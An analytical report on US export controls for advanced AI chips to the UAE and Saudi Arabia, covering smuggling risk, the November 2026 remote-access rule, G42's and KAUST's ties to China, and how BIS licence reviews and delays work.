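How much the lack of public cases proves depends on how likely a scheme is to be exposed. If each scheme independently had a 25 per cent chance of exposure, a figure borrowed from Epoch AI's middle assumption, a single scheme in the Gulf would have a 75 per cent chance of staying hidden, while ten schemes would have about a 6 per cent chance of all staying hidden. If the chance of exposure were only 10 per cent, all ten would stay hidden about a third of the time. The lack of cases is therefore decent evidence against a Gulf smuggling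 industry like the one in South-East Asia, but poor evidence that no diversion took place.

The true chance that smuggling in the Gulf is exposed could be well below the worldwide average. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as its duties grew, and that smugglers had probably earned more than twice that budget from three reported cases. Inspections can also fail to catch smuggling. Epoch AI notes that one $120 million equipment order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet it still appears among the deals that supplied China. A state-owned AI company that depends on future American chips has more to lose from smuggling than a shell company does, but local officials might also hesitate to expose a company close to the ruling family.

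The licence requirement may explain part of the difference. Slow licensing meant that fewer chips reached the Gulf to be diverted, and smugglers had good reason to prefer countries without a licence requirement. The public record fits both a defender's argument that the controls worked and a critic's argument that the Gulf never posed much of a smuggling risk.

Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully, so the absence of prosecutions is almost no evidence that they weren't renting them in the Gulf. The smuggling estimates also exclude rented computing power. A Gulf data centre could therefore have served Chinese customers for years without appearing in a prosecution or in those estimates.

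### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule in mid-November 2026 that covers rentals directly. It took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its powers under the 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice and comment.

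The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

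Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million TPP in total. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

KAUST could have devoted roughly a quarter of its 3,000 H100s to Chinese companies before exceeding the limit. The 384 A100s used to train Falcon have a total processing performance of about 1.9 million, so an operator can still rent Chinese customers around six times that much without a licence under this control. The limit will hinder companies training frontier models, but not those that build smaller models or need moderate capacity to serve users.

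Several provisions address weaknesses in the older system:

- **Linked sites** count together if they share resources and workloads as one system.
- **Later changes** count too. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale.
- **Existing services** above the threshold need a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027. Operators without one risk future export restrictions.
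- **Foreign-made equipment** containing the chips is covered however small the American share of its value. The EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users, reasoning that they do not pose the same security threat. EconoTimes reports that operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use this exemption.

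The control still depends on what the operator and its suppliers know. BIS expects them to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by people or companies in the embargoed countries, but officials cannot check this by inspecting servers. Morrison Foerster also warned that BIS made "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments serving Chinese companies remotely. Operators that relied on the 2009 advice may have to argue about whether they acted legally.

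A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The commerce secretary can add more countries. BIS did not publish country-by-country evidence for choosing these five, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) noted. The October 2023 rule had the same fault, but known smuggling cases at least support the new rule's choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

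The November rule also changed the text of the older licence requirement to match how BIS was already enforcing it, which made little difference to Saudi buyers. The diffusion rule had rewritten the requirement to cover the most powerful chips worldwide. From May 2025 BIS left that text in place but enforced it only for the countries and companies that the 2023 rule had covered. Some exporters wondered whether the control on Chinese subsidiaries abroad had lapsed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that it had not.

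### What the rule implies for the Gulf

The five countries that BIS listed as having a high risk of diversion include none in the Gulf, but BIS was adding countries that the licence requirement did not already cover. The requirement still applied to Saudi Arabia and to the UAE, except for the UAE's government and approved companies, so the two countries' absence from the list does not mean that BIS found them safe.

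The stronger criticism is that BIS began requiring licenses for sales to Singapore and Malaysia, the best-documented diversion route, three years later than for sales to the Gulf. With the information available later, BIS would have found it hard to justify ranking Saudi Arabia above Singapore for smuggling risk in 2023. Officials can be partly excused for not predicting the route, since CNAS had seen only small-scale smuggling in 2023. They had less excuse for leaving the gap open after the press began reporting large cases in 2024.

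The rule supports officials' concern that Chinese companies could rent chips in Gulf data centres. BIS now considers such remote use a serious enough threat to require licences for it worldwide, and Gulf cloud companies planned to sell this service. Reviewing hardware sales to the Gulf was a reasonable stopgap while BIS had no control on rentals, but it was uneven because it left out operators elsewhere.

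The new rental control appears to apply even to the UAE's approved buyers. In July 2026 BIS wrote that approval does not override the end-use and end-user rules in part 744 of the EAR, and it put the new control in that part. If Core42 devoted more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its licence-free status would not cover the arrangement. BIS also said it might downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could lose the A:5 listing it had gained four months earlier.

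A licence requirement for the Gulf is less necessary when a worldwide rule covers rentals. It still lets officials question a buyer before the chips arrive, which matters most if they doubt that the buyer will report its customers honestly. Gulf buyers' dealings with China determine whether officials had grounds for such doubts.

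## The UAE's and Saudi Arabia's ties to China

US officials had more public reasons to worry about the UAE's ties to China than about Saudi Arabia's, though the gravest claims about the UAE come from anonymous sources. Some of the ties are undisputed because the companies involved announced or later admitted them. A member of Congress alleged others in a signed letter. Public information about missiles and military bases comes mostly from unnamed people who described classified intelligence to journalists.

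### Huawei networks, the F-35 and Khalifa Port

The first dispute was over phone networks. In 2019 the Emirati telecoms company Etisalat (now e&) hired the Chinese company Huawei, which is under US sanctions, to build 5G towers. According to The Washington Institute, a US think tank, the contract angered both the Trump and Biden administrations. Officials feared that Chinese companies could spy on American organisations working in the same networks. The institute cites no case of such spying in the UAE. It counts at least four more Emirati deals with Huawei between February 2023 and February 2024.

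The argument became more serious in 2020, when the United States agreed to sell the UAE F-35 fighter jets as an incentive to normalize relations with Israel. US officials did not want technology around the jets to reach China. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2023) dates the signed deal, which also included Reaper drones, to 20 January 2021, the day Biden took office. The sale never went through. Mazzetti and Wong (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* that US agencies began looking more closely at G42 around this time.

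Lubold and Strobel (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Secret Chinese Port Project in Persian Gulf Rattles U.S. Relations With U.A.E* that US intelligence agencies had learned in the spring of 2021 of secret Chinese construction at a port in the UAE, which they suspected was a military facility. The site was Khalifa Port, about 80 kilometres from the city of Abu Dhabi. Middle East Eye's *UAE halts construction at Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi* described the evidence as a huge hole dug for a multi-storey building. Such a hole would suit a warehouse as well as a barracks, so officials presumably had other intelligence that they did not publish.

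The UAE's embassy in Washington denied any plan or talks to host a Chinese base, according to The New Arab's *Work on suspected 'Chinese military base' in UAE abandoned after US intervention* (2021). In December 2021 Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president, confirmed that the country had stopped the work but said that "these facilities were not really military facilities", as quoted by the Middle East Institute. Both governments therefore agree that the UAE halted construction at American request, but they disagree about what the Chinese were building.

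Intelligence documents leaked in 2023 suggested that construction had continued. According to CSIS's *Dire Straits*, the US Defense Department lists the UAE among the countries where China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have considered a base. Middle East Eye has also reported a US intelligence assessment that PLA personnel were at an important military base in Abu Dhabi. The leak and the assessment are unconfirmed.

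This mattered to chip licensing, even though it didn't involve AI chips, because officials would have to rely partly on Emirati promises about who used the chips. If the UAE had quietly let work at the port resume after saying that it had stopped, officials would have less reason to trust those promises.

### The intelligence warnings about G42

On 27 November 2023, ten days after the chip licence requirement took effect, Mazzetti and Wong reported in the New York Times that the CIA and other agencies had warned about G42's work with large Chinese companies, including Huawei. Officials feared that American technology could pass through G42 to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Two officials said the agencies had also warned that the genetic data of millions of Americans might reach the Chinese government through G42. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had raised the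 subject with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House in June, and US officials had mentioned possible sanctions against the company.

Many of the business ties in the report were already public. During the pandemic, G42 worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid tests and with the drug company Sinopharm on a vaccine. Bloomberg had reported that G42 bought about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. A G42 executive acknowledged that the company's older infrastructure included Chinese hardware.

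Other ties concerned G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who gave up US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. He had run Pegasus (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name), a subsidiary of the Emirati hacking and surveillance company DarkMatter. In 2017 Pegasus agreed with Huawei to develop surveillance technology for police forces. Company records examined by The Wire China list Xiao as executive director of a Beijing subsidiary that Pegasus opened in 2015, though its activities are unclear. A company under Xiao also helped to run ToTok, a messaging app that US intelligence identified as an Emirati spying tool. Chinese engineers had helped to create the app, but the alleged spying was by the Emirati government, so it is little evidence of whether China had access to G42's computers.

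Mazzetti and Wong could not establish what the CIA had concluded in its classified profile of Xiao. They noted that intelligence agencies find it hard to tell whether a foreign company that does business in China has links to the Chinese military. They described no case in which G42 had passed on an American chip or rented one to a Chinese military user. Andrew Feldman, head of the US chip company Cerebras, which was building a supercomputer with G42, said no US official had ever raised these concerns with his company.

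### The House committee's letter

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo with accusations that went further than the newspaper's. He wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He also linked Xiao to a network of companies that he said supported human rights abuses and "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

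He argued that there was a significant risk of American hardware and software at G42 being diverted to G42's affiliates in China. He also warned that Huawei could obtain advanced hardware or cloud computing through partners like G42, which would weaken the export controls on Huawei.

Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates for the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that US exporters generally cannot supply without a licence. Ten of the 13 have a Chinese city in their names. If the department decided against listing any of them, he wanted an explanation by 2 February.

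The letter added less evidence than its tone suggests. Gallagher attributed the central claim about Xiao to "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he did not attach. For much of the rest he cited press articles, including the New York Times report from five weeks earlier, so the letter does not independently confirm that report. Some of the links to China were also remote. For example, he objected that G42 had a research partnership with an American AI company because the Chinese company Tencent had been an early investor in it.

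The Commerce Department did not blacklist G42. US officials had discussed doing so but decided to try persuasion first, according to *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026.

The committee remained dissatisfied, and in July 2024 its staff travelled to the Gulf to look into chip transfers. The UAE's ambassador blocked their meetings with G42, according to The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers*. The embassy said it had learned of the trip only at the last minute and that Emirati officials had already met the committee several times. A committee spokesperson said the refusal caused "even more concerns". The refusal was a poor way to reassure Congress, but it is not evidence that chips were diverted.

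### G42's answers and its break with Chinese suppliers

G42 told the New York Times that it complied fully with US rules and was already looking for American suppliers to replace its Chinese hardware. It replied to the committee's letter that it worked within "strict compliance and ethical boundaries", but did not explain what those were. Xiao was more specific at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days after the newspaper report. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, quotes his assurance that G42 let no sensitive information leak from its data centre. But Xiao added that the company lost that control once its customers had the data or models. Removing Huawei's servers would not fix this weakness.

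In December 2023 G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later G42's investment arm said it had sold all its holdings in China.

Outside evidence is stronger for G42's removal of Huawei hardware than for its sale of investments. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a visit to the UAE by a group of American scholars in late 2024. Microsoft officials told the scholars that Microsoft staff had watched workers strip out and discard Huawei equipment at G42's sites. Microsoft had an interest in saying this because it had invested in G42 and wanted chip licences, but it also had a lot to lose if it misled US officials about something they could inspect. In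 June 2024 the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra publicly welcomed Microsoft's investment because it had pushed Huawei out, Fortune (2024) reported.

How much equipment G42 removed is less clear. One of its representatives told the scholars that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, while The Wall Street Journal put the Huawei equipment at $150 million. The larger figure covers all Chinese suppliers. It may also reflect purchase prices, since G42 admitted that much of the hardware had already lost much of its value. Without an inventory, it is impossible to reconcile the two figures.

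G42 said it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and in xFusion and Honor, two former Huawei businesses, but the investments may have stayed with a company tied to the Emirati state. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. If so, G42 no longer had a financial interest in the Chinese companies, but Sheikh Tahnoon was still responsible for the investments. The removal of Huawei equipment matters more for chip security, because a small shareholding in ByteDance gives ByteDance no access to G42's servers.

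G42's break with China also did not bind other Emirati companies. In February 2024 e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that covered data centres. At the time e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. The CSIS paper could not determine whether Huawei's work might affect data centres run by American companies. It also described as odd Beijing's failure to complain about G42's removal of Chinese equipment, since China had retaliated against other countries for similar steps, and raised the possibility that the two governments had a quiet understanding. Another possibility is that China decided the hardware was not worth a quarrel with a major trading partner.

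### What US intelligence reportedly concluded

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a much more serious allegation. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the story, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, US agencies obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that later helped extend the range of two Chinese air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Two sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) quotes a former official who told the Financial Times that "intel was flashing red" about the UAE's drift towards China.

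G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory". The newspaper's sources did not establish that G42 knew the PLA would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025), a brief from the think tank FDD, described G42's involvement as unconfirmed, even though FDD wanted Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

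If true, the allegation is the strongest public reason for the Biden administration's caution. It would also help explain why US demands on G42 hardened in 2023. However, the only technology the sources identified was software, and a licence requirement for H100s would not have stopped G42 from sending software to Huawei. The allegation is relevant to chips because it concerns how carefully G42 handled sensitive technology before it broke with its Chinese partners.

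According to The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation, Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in the spring of 2023 that the UAE had to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June US officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42, and he agreed. Estevez later concluded that G42 was keeping its commitments, but others in the administration doubted it, so the White House asked the CIA for help. The agency sent a senior officer, John Gannon, to Abu Dhabi, where he spent more than six months dealing with Sheikh Tahnoon and Xiao.

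Xiao offered the Americans access to G42's data centres and employees. By Nasha Niva's account, US intelligence sometimes found facts that contradicted his promises. Gannon then raised them with Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. In late 2023 and early 2024, officials therefore could not rely on G42's assurances alone, but the US could detect at least some breaches and get G42 to correct them.

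The Jerusalem Post reported that the investigation helped to ease US suspicions of G42. *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that American spies had searched at length and found only normal business. That overstates the findings, since Gannon reportedly uncovered contradictions. Gannon's own judgement also warrants some caution. Supporters of cooperation at the National Security Council distrusted the CIA's analysts and called him for his personal opinion, which suggests that the analysts were more sceptical than he was. After leaving the agency, he became a consultant to American businesspeople in the UAE.

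### Saudi research, cloud and investment ties

The Saudi record is shorter and consists mostly of open research and business. The best-known case involved KAUST, the university that had ordered 3,000 H100s. Jinchao Xu, a Chinese-American mathematician at KAUST, launched an Arabic-focused language model called AceGPT with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. In October 2023, a week before BIS released the chip rule, Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* that people at KAUST feared such work could make the university lose its American chips.

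They feared Washington's reaction and did not accuse KAUST of diverting anything. Still, Martin Chorzempa, an analyst whom DW interviewed, raised the possibility that Chinese AI researchers could get access to the chips they lack by working in the Gulf. Officials could address this with a licence that limits who may have an account on the cluster. KAUST's next president, Sir Edward Byrne, signalled that the university would end its Chinese ties if they threatened its access to US chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

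Huawei also operated in Saudi Arabia, where it was allowed to open a cloud data centre to support government services and Arabic language models, according to the blog Informed Comment (2023). This gave Huawei a foothold among Saudi government customers but no right to American chips, because the presumption of denial for Chinese companies applied there too. The remaining risk was that a Saudi buyer might pass its chips to Huawei without authorisation or use them on Huawei's behalf.

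In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, part of Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm, had invested in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of chatbots that compete with ChatGPT (Al-Monitor, 2024). Three months earlier, G42 had said that it had sold its Chinese holdings. The Aramco investment arguably bore more directly on the US concern than G42's stake in ByteDance had, because Zhipu mainly built large language models and could use the money to buy or rent computing power.

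The same month, Amit Midha, chief executive of Alat, a Saudi state company for advanced manufacturing, told Bloomberg that Alat would divest from China if the United States asked. Firstpost reported that Midha called the United States the kingdom's main partner for AI and chips. The offer was conditional, which suggests that Washington had not yet demanded a full break. Midha could make it only for Alat, not for Aramco or the Saudi ministries that used Huawei's cloud.

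### Which ties mattered for chips

Most of these ties had only an indirect connection to AI chips, and a licence condition or contract could end some of them far more easily than others:

| Tie | Public evidence | Bearing on chips | Could a contract end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment at G42 | G42 admitted using Chinese hardware | Direct: it could share data centres with US chips | Yes, and inspectors can check |
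| G42's Chinese shareholdings | G42 says it sold them; press reports say Lunate took them over | Weak | Yes, but another state fund can buy them |
| G42 technology in Chinese missiles | Anonymous sources; G42 denies it | Indirect: evidence about G42's conduct | It can forbid new transfers |
| e&'s work with Huawei | Public agreements | Possible, through shared networks | Yes, at considerable cost |
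| Chinese building at Khalifa Port | Both sides confirm the halt but dispute the purpose | None, beyond trust in the UAE | No |
| KAUST's work with Shenzhen | Public research | Direct if partners can use the cluster | Yes |
| Huawei's Saudi cloud | Public | Weak unless Saudi buyers share chips | Only if the Saudi government agrees |
| Aramco's stake in Zhipu | Press report | Indirect: it funds a Chinese AI developer | Yes |

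The UAE's record was worse on security because it included a suspected military site and the missile allegation. Officials have made no comparable public claim about Saudi Arabia. One former senior US official told Middle East Eye that "the Saudis might be a little better" than the Emiratis on loyalty. Trump adviser David Sacks went further in 2025, dismissing the risk of sharing chips with a "friend like Saudi Arabia", as quoted by EnterpriseAM. Both remarks are opinions, and neither man offered evidence about particular buyers.

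The UAE's ties were easier to deal with, however. Most of the AI-related ones ran through G42, whose chairman was also the official responsible for national security, so US officials could take their demands to one person. Saudi ties were spread across a university, an oil company's investment fund and several parts of the government. US officials had less reason for alarm about Saudi Arabia, but they also had no single company whose behaviour they could change and cite as proof of progress.

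### The case for dealing with both powers

Gulf leaders see no reason to cut ties with China altogether. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023 by Emirati estimates. The Emirati foreign ministry says that about 60 per cent of China's trade with the Middle East and North Africa passes through the UAE. In 2022 the UAE president's diplomatic adviser said the country had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers". An Emirati strategist told the CSIS group that completely decoupling from China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers.

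Emirati officials proposed separating AI from the rest of the UAE's relationship with China. One top-level official told the same group that the UAE had to decouple from China in sensitive technology, "in that isolated part of our economy". Emirati officials accepted the security argument for chip controls but thought Washington applied them unfairly. One objected to sharing a country group with "our crazy neighbors". That official, or another, said the government hesitated to cut more ties until the United States explained what the UAE would get in return. The complaint was fair, because the rule gave countries no way to leave group D:4.

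Emirati and company officials also warned that refusals would help China. A Microsoft representative told the group that Huawei was using slow US approvals to win back Emirati customers. In June 2024 Xiao told US officials that Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek could soon endanger the American lead unless Washington worked with G42. Some of the officials rejected this. DeepSeek's success seven months later made his warning about Chinese developers look much more credible, but it did not show that selling chips to G42 would have slowed DeepSeek.

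Saudi Arabia also calls China a comprehensive strategic partner. In a paper on the kingdom's technology cooperation with China, Alsudairi, Hai and Alahmad argue that Beijing adapts to local factors rather than simply imposing its own methods. On that reading, Huawei's data centre and the Shenzhen partnership served Saudi aims, and Riyadh could drop either one if American chips were worth more to it.

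US officials told their Emirati counterparts that they had to choose between the United States and China on AI and other sensitive technology. Raimondo reportedly warned them that it was "one strike and you're out". In 2023, a National Security Council spokeswoman called the UAE an "important partner" but said the administration was determined to keep China from using sensitive American technology to gain military and intelligence advantages.

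The two sides therefore agreed more than the demand to choose suggests. Both accepted that the UAE's AI industry should be separated from China, but they disagreed about which other ties should be restricted. American officials had a strong case for excluding Huawei from any building that held American chips, and for asking who rented the chips. They had a weaker case for treating the UAE's trade or diplomacy with China as a reason to restrict chips, since the United States itself trades heavily with China. Military cooperation is harder to dismiss. In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, and CSIS notes that the PLA may have learned about Western aircraft there. Biden still named the UAE a Major Defense Partner two months later.

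The Trump administration eventually stopped asking the UAE to address its ties to China before easing export controls. The UAE offered no visible concessions on its relationship with China when BIS moved it to A:5 in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Saudi Arabia stayed in group D, though it had fewer publicly known ties to China. The difference in treatment must therefore have had other causes, including the UAE's support against Iran.

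### What only classified evidence could show

The number of articles about G42 makes the public evidence look stronger than it is. Accounts of the missile allegation trace back to one Financial Times report and its unnamed sources. Gallagher drew on the New York Times, and minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee later repeated many of the same claims. G42's business ties are well documented and gave BIS good reason to question the company before licensing chips, but they do not show that G42 diverted chips or let the Chinese military use them.

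Intelligence files might contain information that company records lack, such as what technology G42 allegedly gave Huawei and whether anyone at G42 knew where it was going. Intercepted messages could reveal what China intended to build at Khalifa Port. Officials may also know which of Xiao's promises proved false, and whether the breach involved a forgotten Huawei router or a hidden Chinese customer. A hidden customer would matter far more for chip licences. For Saudi Arabia, the files might show whether Chinese agencies had tried to use KAUST's research partnerships to gain access to its computers.

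Officials who learned of the 2022 intelligence disagreed, however, over whether G42 had understood the military use of its technology. Two years later, the administration was still split over whether to trust the company, even after an audit demand, repeated visits and a CIA officer's months in Abu Dhabi.

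## Licence reviews, delays and conditions

Sellers applied for licences to ship chips to the Gulf while officials argued over how far to trust G42. Under the written rules, applications for Emirati and Saudi buyers carried a presumption of approval, and officials had 90 days to settle each case. But Microsoft reportedly got its licence for the UAE about five months after announcing a partnership that depended on it, and KAUST took over the AI half of its supercomputer almost two years late.

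### From application to decision

The 90-day period starts when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registers an application. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing procedure, gives BIS nine days to check the paperwork and either decide the case or send it to other departments. BIS officials consider the item, its planned use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Officials reviewing an application to supply G42 would therefore probably have considered the CIA's warnings, whatever the exporter wrote on the form.

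The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can each review any licence application. Defense and State had the strongest interest in AI chips, because BIS had classed the chip licence requirement as a regional stability control, and both departments follow those controls closely. Energy deals mainly with nuclear items. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. To recommend refusal, it must cite the law and the regulation it relies on. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

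If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, after hearing the departments | 14, then 5 to appeal | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 74 |
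| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 90 |

No department has a veto at the lower levels, but one that objects can keep a case open through appeals for another 51 days after the recommendations are in. A Senate-confirmed official can take a case to the Advisory Committee. Only the head of a department can take it further, and the last appeal goes to the president.

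### How a case can stall

Much of the wait does not count towards the 90 days. If the exporter agrees to a delay, BIS can pause the count while the exporter answers questions or considers proposed conditions. An exporter could refuse the delay, but officials might then reject the application.

The clock also stops for pre-licence checks, in which US officials confirm that the buyer exists and is reliable. If the buyer or its government prevents a check, officials take that into account. The clock stops again if the US requests a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. The State Department has ten days to make the request, and BIS must issue the licence within five days of receiving the assurance. The foreign government has no deadline, so an application that depended on assurances from Abu Dhabi could stay open for months without breaking the 90-day rule.

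BIS can also return an application that has serious gaps. If the exporter resubmits it, BIS treats it as a new application and the review period starts over.

Refusing a licence takes more work than leaving a case open. BIS has to notify the exporter in writing, give the legal basis, explain its specific concerns as far as security allows, and describe any changes that would make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond and can appeal once the refusal is final. BIS does not have to give any of these explanations while a case is pending. A department that misses its review deadline loses its say in the decision, but the exporter does not automatically get a licence if BIS misses a deadline.

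A presumption of approval could exist alongside long delays because it governed the outcome of a review but not its length. It also left officials free to attach conditions. An official who wanted to know more about a buyer's Chinese customers could ask another question without arguing for refusal. Workload is a less likely explanation for the delays, since BIS had expected only about 200 extra applications a year from all the affected countries, although a few very large orders could each take a lot of work.

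### The slowdown of spring 2024

Bloomberg reported on 30 May 2024 that US officials had slowed the licensing of large AI chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the national security implications of AI development there (Hawkins and King, 2024, *US Officials Rein In AI Chip Sales to Middle East*). According to the full article, which the trade publication AJOT carried, officials were focusing on high-volume sales but had no firm definition of a large shipment, and it was unclear how long the review would take.

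Bloomberg relied almost entirely on unnamed sources for its report of a slowdown in AI chip licensing. Some said officials had delayed applications or left them unanswered "in the past several weeks". Only one said the affected buyers included customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The sources also said the slowdown was meant to give Washington time to develop a strategy for advanced chips overseas and to negotiate who would run and secure the data centres used to train AI models.

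The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor denied the slowdown. It said publicly that "protecting national security" was its highest priority and that it conducted extensive due diligence with other departments on applications to ship the most advanced technology. Zafar noted in *NVIDIA, AMD & Others Face A.I. Chip Licensing Pressure* that the department had denied similar claims the year before. Its failure to deny this one is therefore weak evidence that the slowdown was real. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras declined to comment.

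Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, had visited the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait earlier in May as part of discussions about the technology, and her trip gives the report some support. Another unnamed person told Bloomberg that, while in the UAE, she had indicated that the US and the UAE were making progress in working together on chip controls.

The report is good evidence that officials treated large Gulf orders differently that spring. It is weaker evidence of long delays, because an application pending for several weeks may still be well within the 90-day limit. Evidence of longer waits has to come from particular companies and buyers.

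### Cerebras and the machines that stayed in America

In its August 2023 filing, Nvidia disclosed a licence requirement but named no buyers. Cerebras, however, named G42 in its 2024 prospectus for a planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* quotes the company's disclosure that it had a BIS licence to export its CS-2 computers to G42 in the UAE. But every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or going there, and so needed no licence.

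BIS had therefore approved at least one sale to G42 by the time of the prospectus. Cerebras did not say when, so the licence could have come before the slowdown. None of the licensed systems had yet been installed in Abu Dhabi, but G42 was using Cerebras hardware in the United States. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reports that G42 was training models, including the Arabic-English language model Jais, in American data centres through its partnership with Cerebras. In May 2024, the month of the Bloomberg report, G42 committed to buying $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025.

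The arrangement helped US officials because the hardware stayed under American law and inspectors could visit it without asking a foreign government. Officials had less control over the results, since G42 could still copy a finished model to Abu Dhabi.

Cerebras told investors in its 2024 prospectus that export rules had not yet hurt its business in the UAE, although it included the standard warning that licensing took time and that BIS might set burdensome conditions. In its next prospectus, Cerebras (2026) reported that revenue had grown from $290 million in 2024 to $510 million in 2025. G42's share of revenue fell from 85 to 24 per cent, but another Abu Dhabi customer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, accounted for 62 per cent in 2025. Together the two brought in about $439 million that year. The licence requirement did not stop Emirati institutions from buying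 American AI hardware on a large scale, though it gave them a reason to leave the machines in the United States.

### KAUST's wait for its supercomputer

In September 2022, more than a year before the chip rule, KAUST chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to build Shaheen III on its campus. insideHPC's *KAUST Selects HPE Cray EX HPC-AI Supercomputer with NVIDIA and AMD Chips* (2022) described a plan for 704 computing nodes with four Grace Hopper superchips each, or 2,816 in total. Press reports the following year gave a figure of 700 superchips, which seems to be the number of nodes. Each superchip combines a Hopper AI processor with a conventional one, so this may be the same purchase that the Financial Times described as at least 3,000 H100s.

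HPE promised that KAUST's system would be fully operational in 2023. The part built from conventional processors started that year, but the AI part took much longer. According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025), the university took ownership of 2,800 superchips in October 2025, "in full compliance with the export license conditions" set by BIS, and planned to use them from early 2026.

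The chip rule covered AI processors but not ordinary ones, so licensing would explain why the AI half of the machine was late and the other half was on time. A shortage of new AI chips could have had the same effect. KAUST did not say when HPE applied for the licence, when BIS granted it or what the conditions were. The October 2025 date is when ownership changed hands, and the hardware may have arrived earlier.

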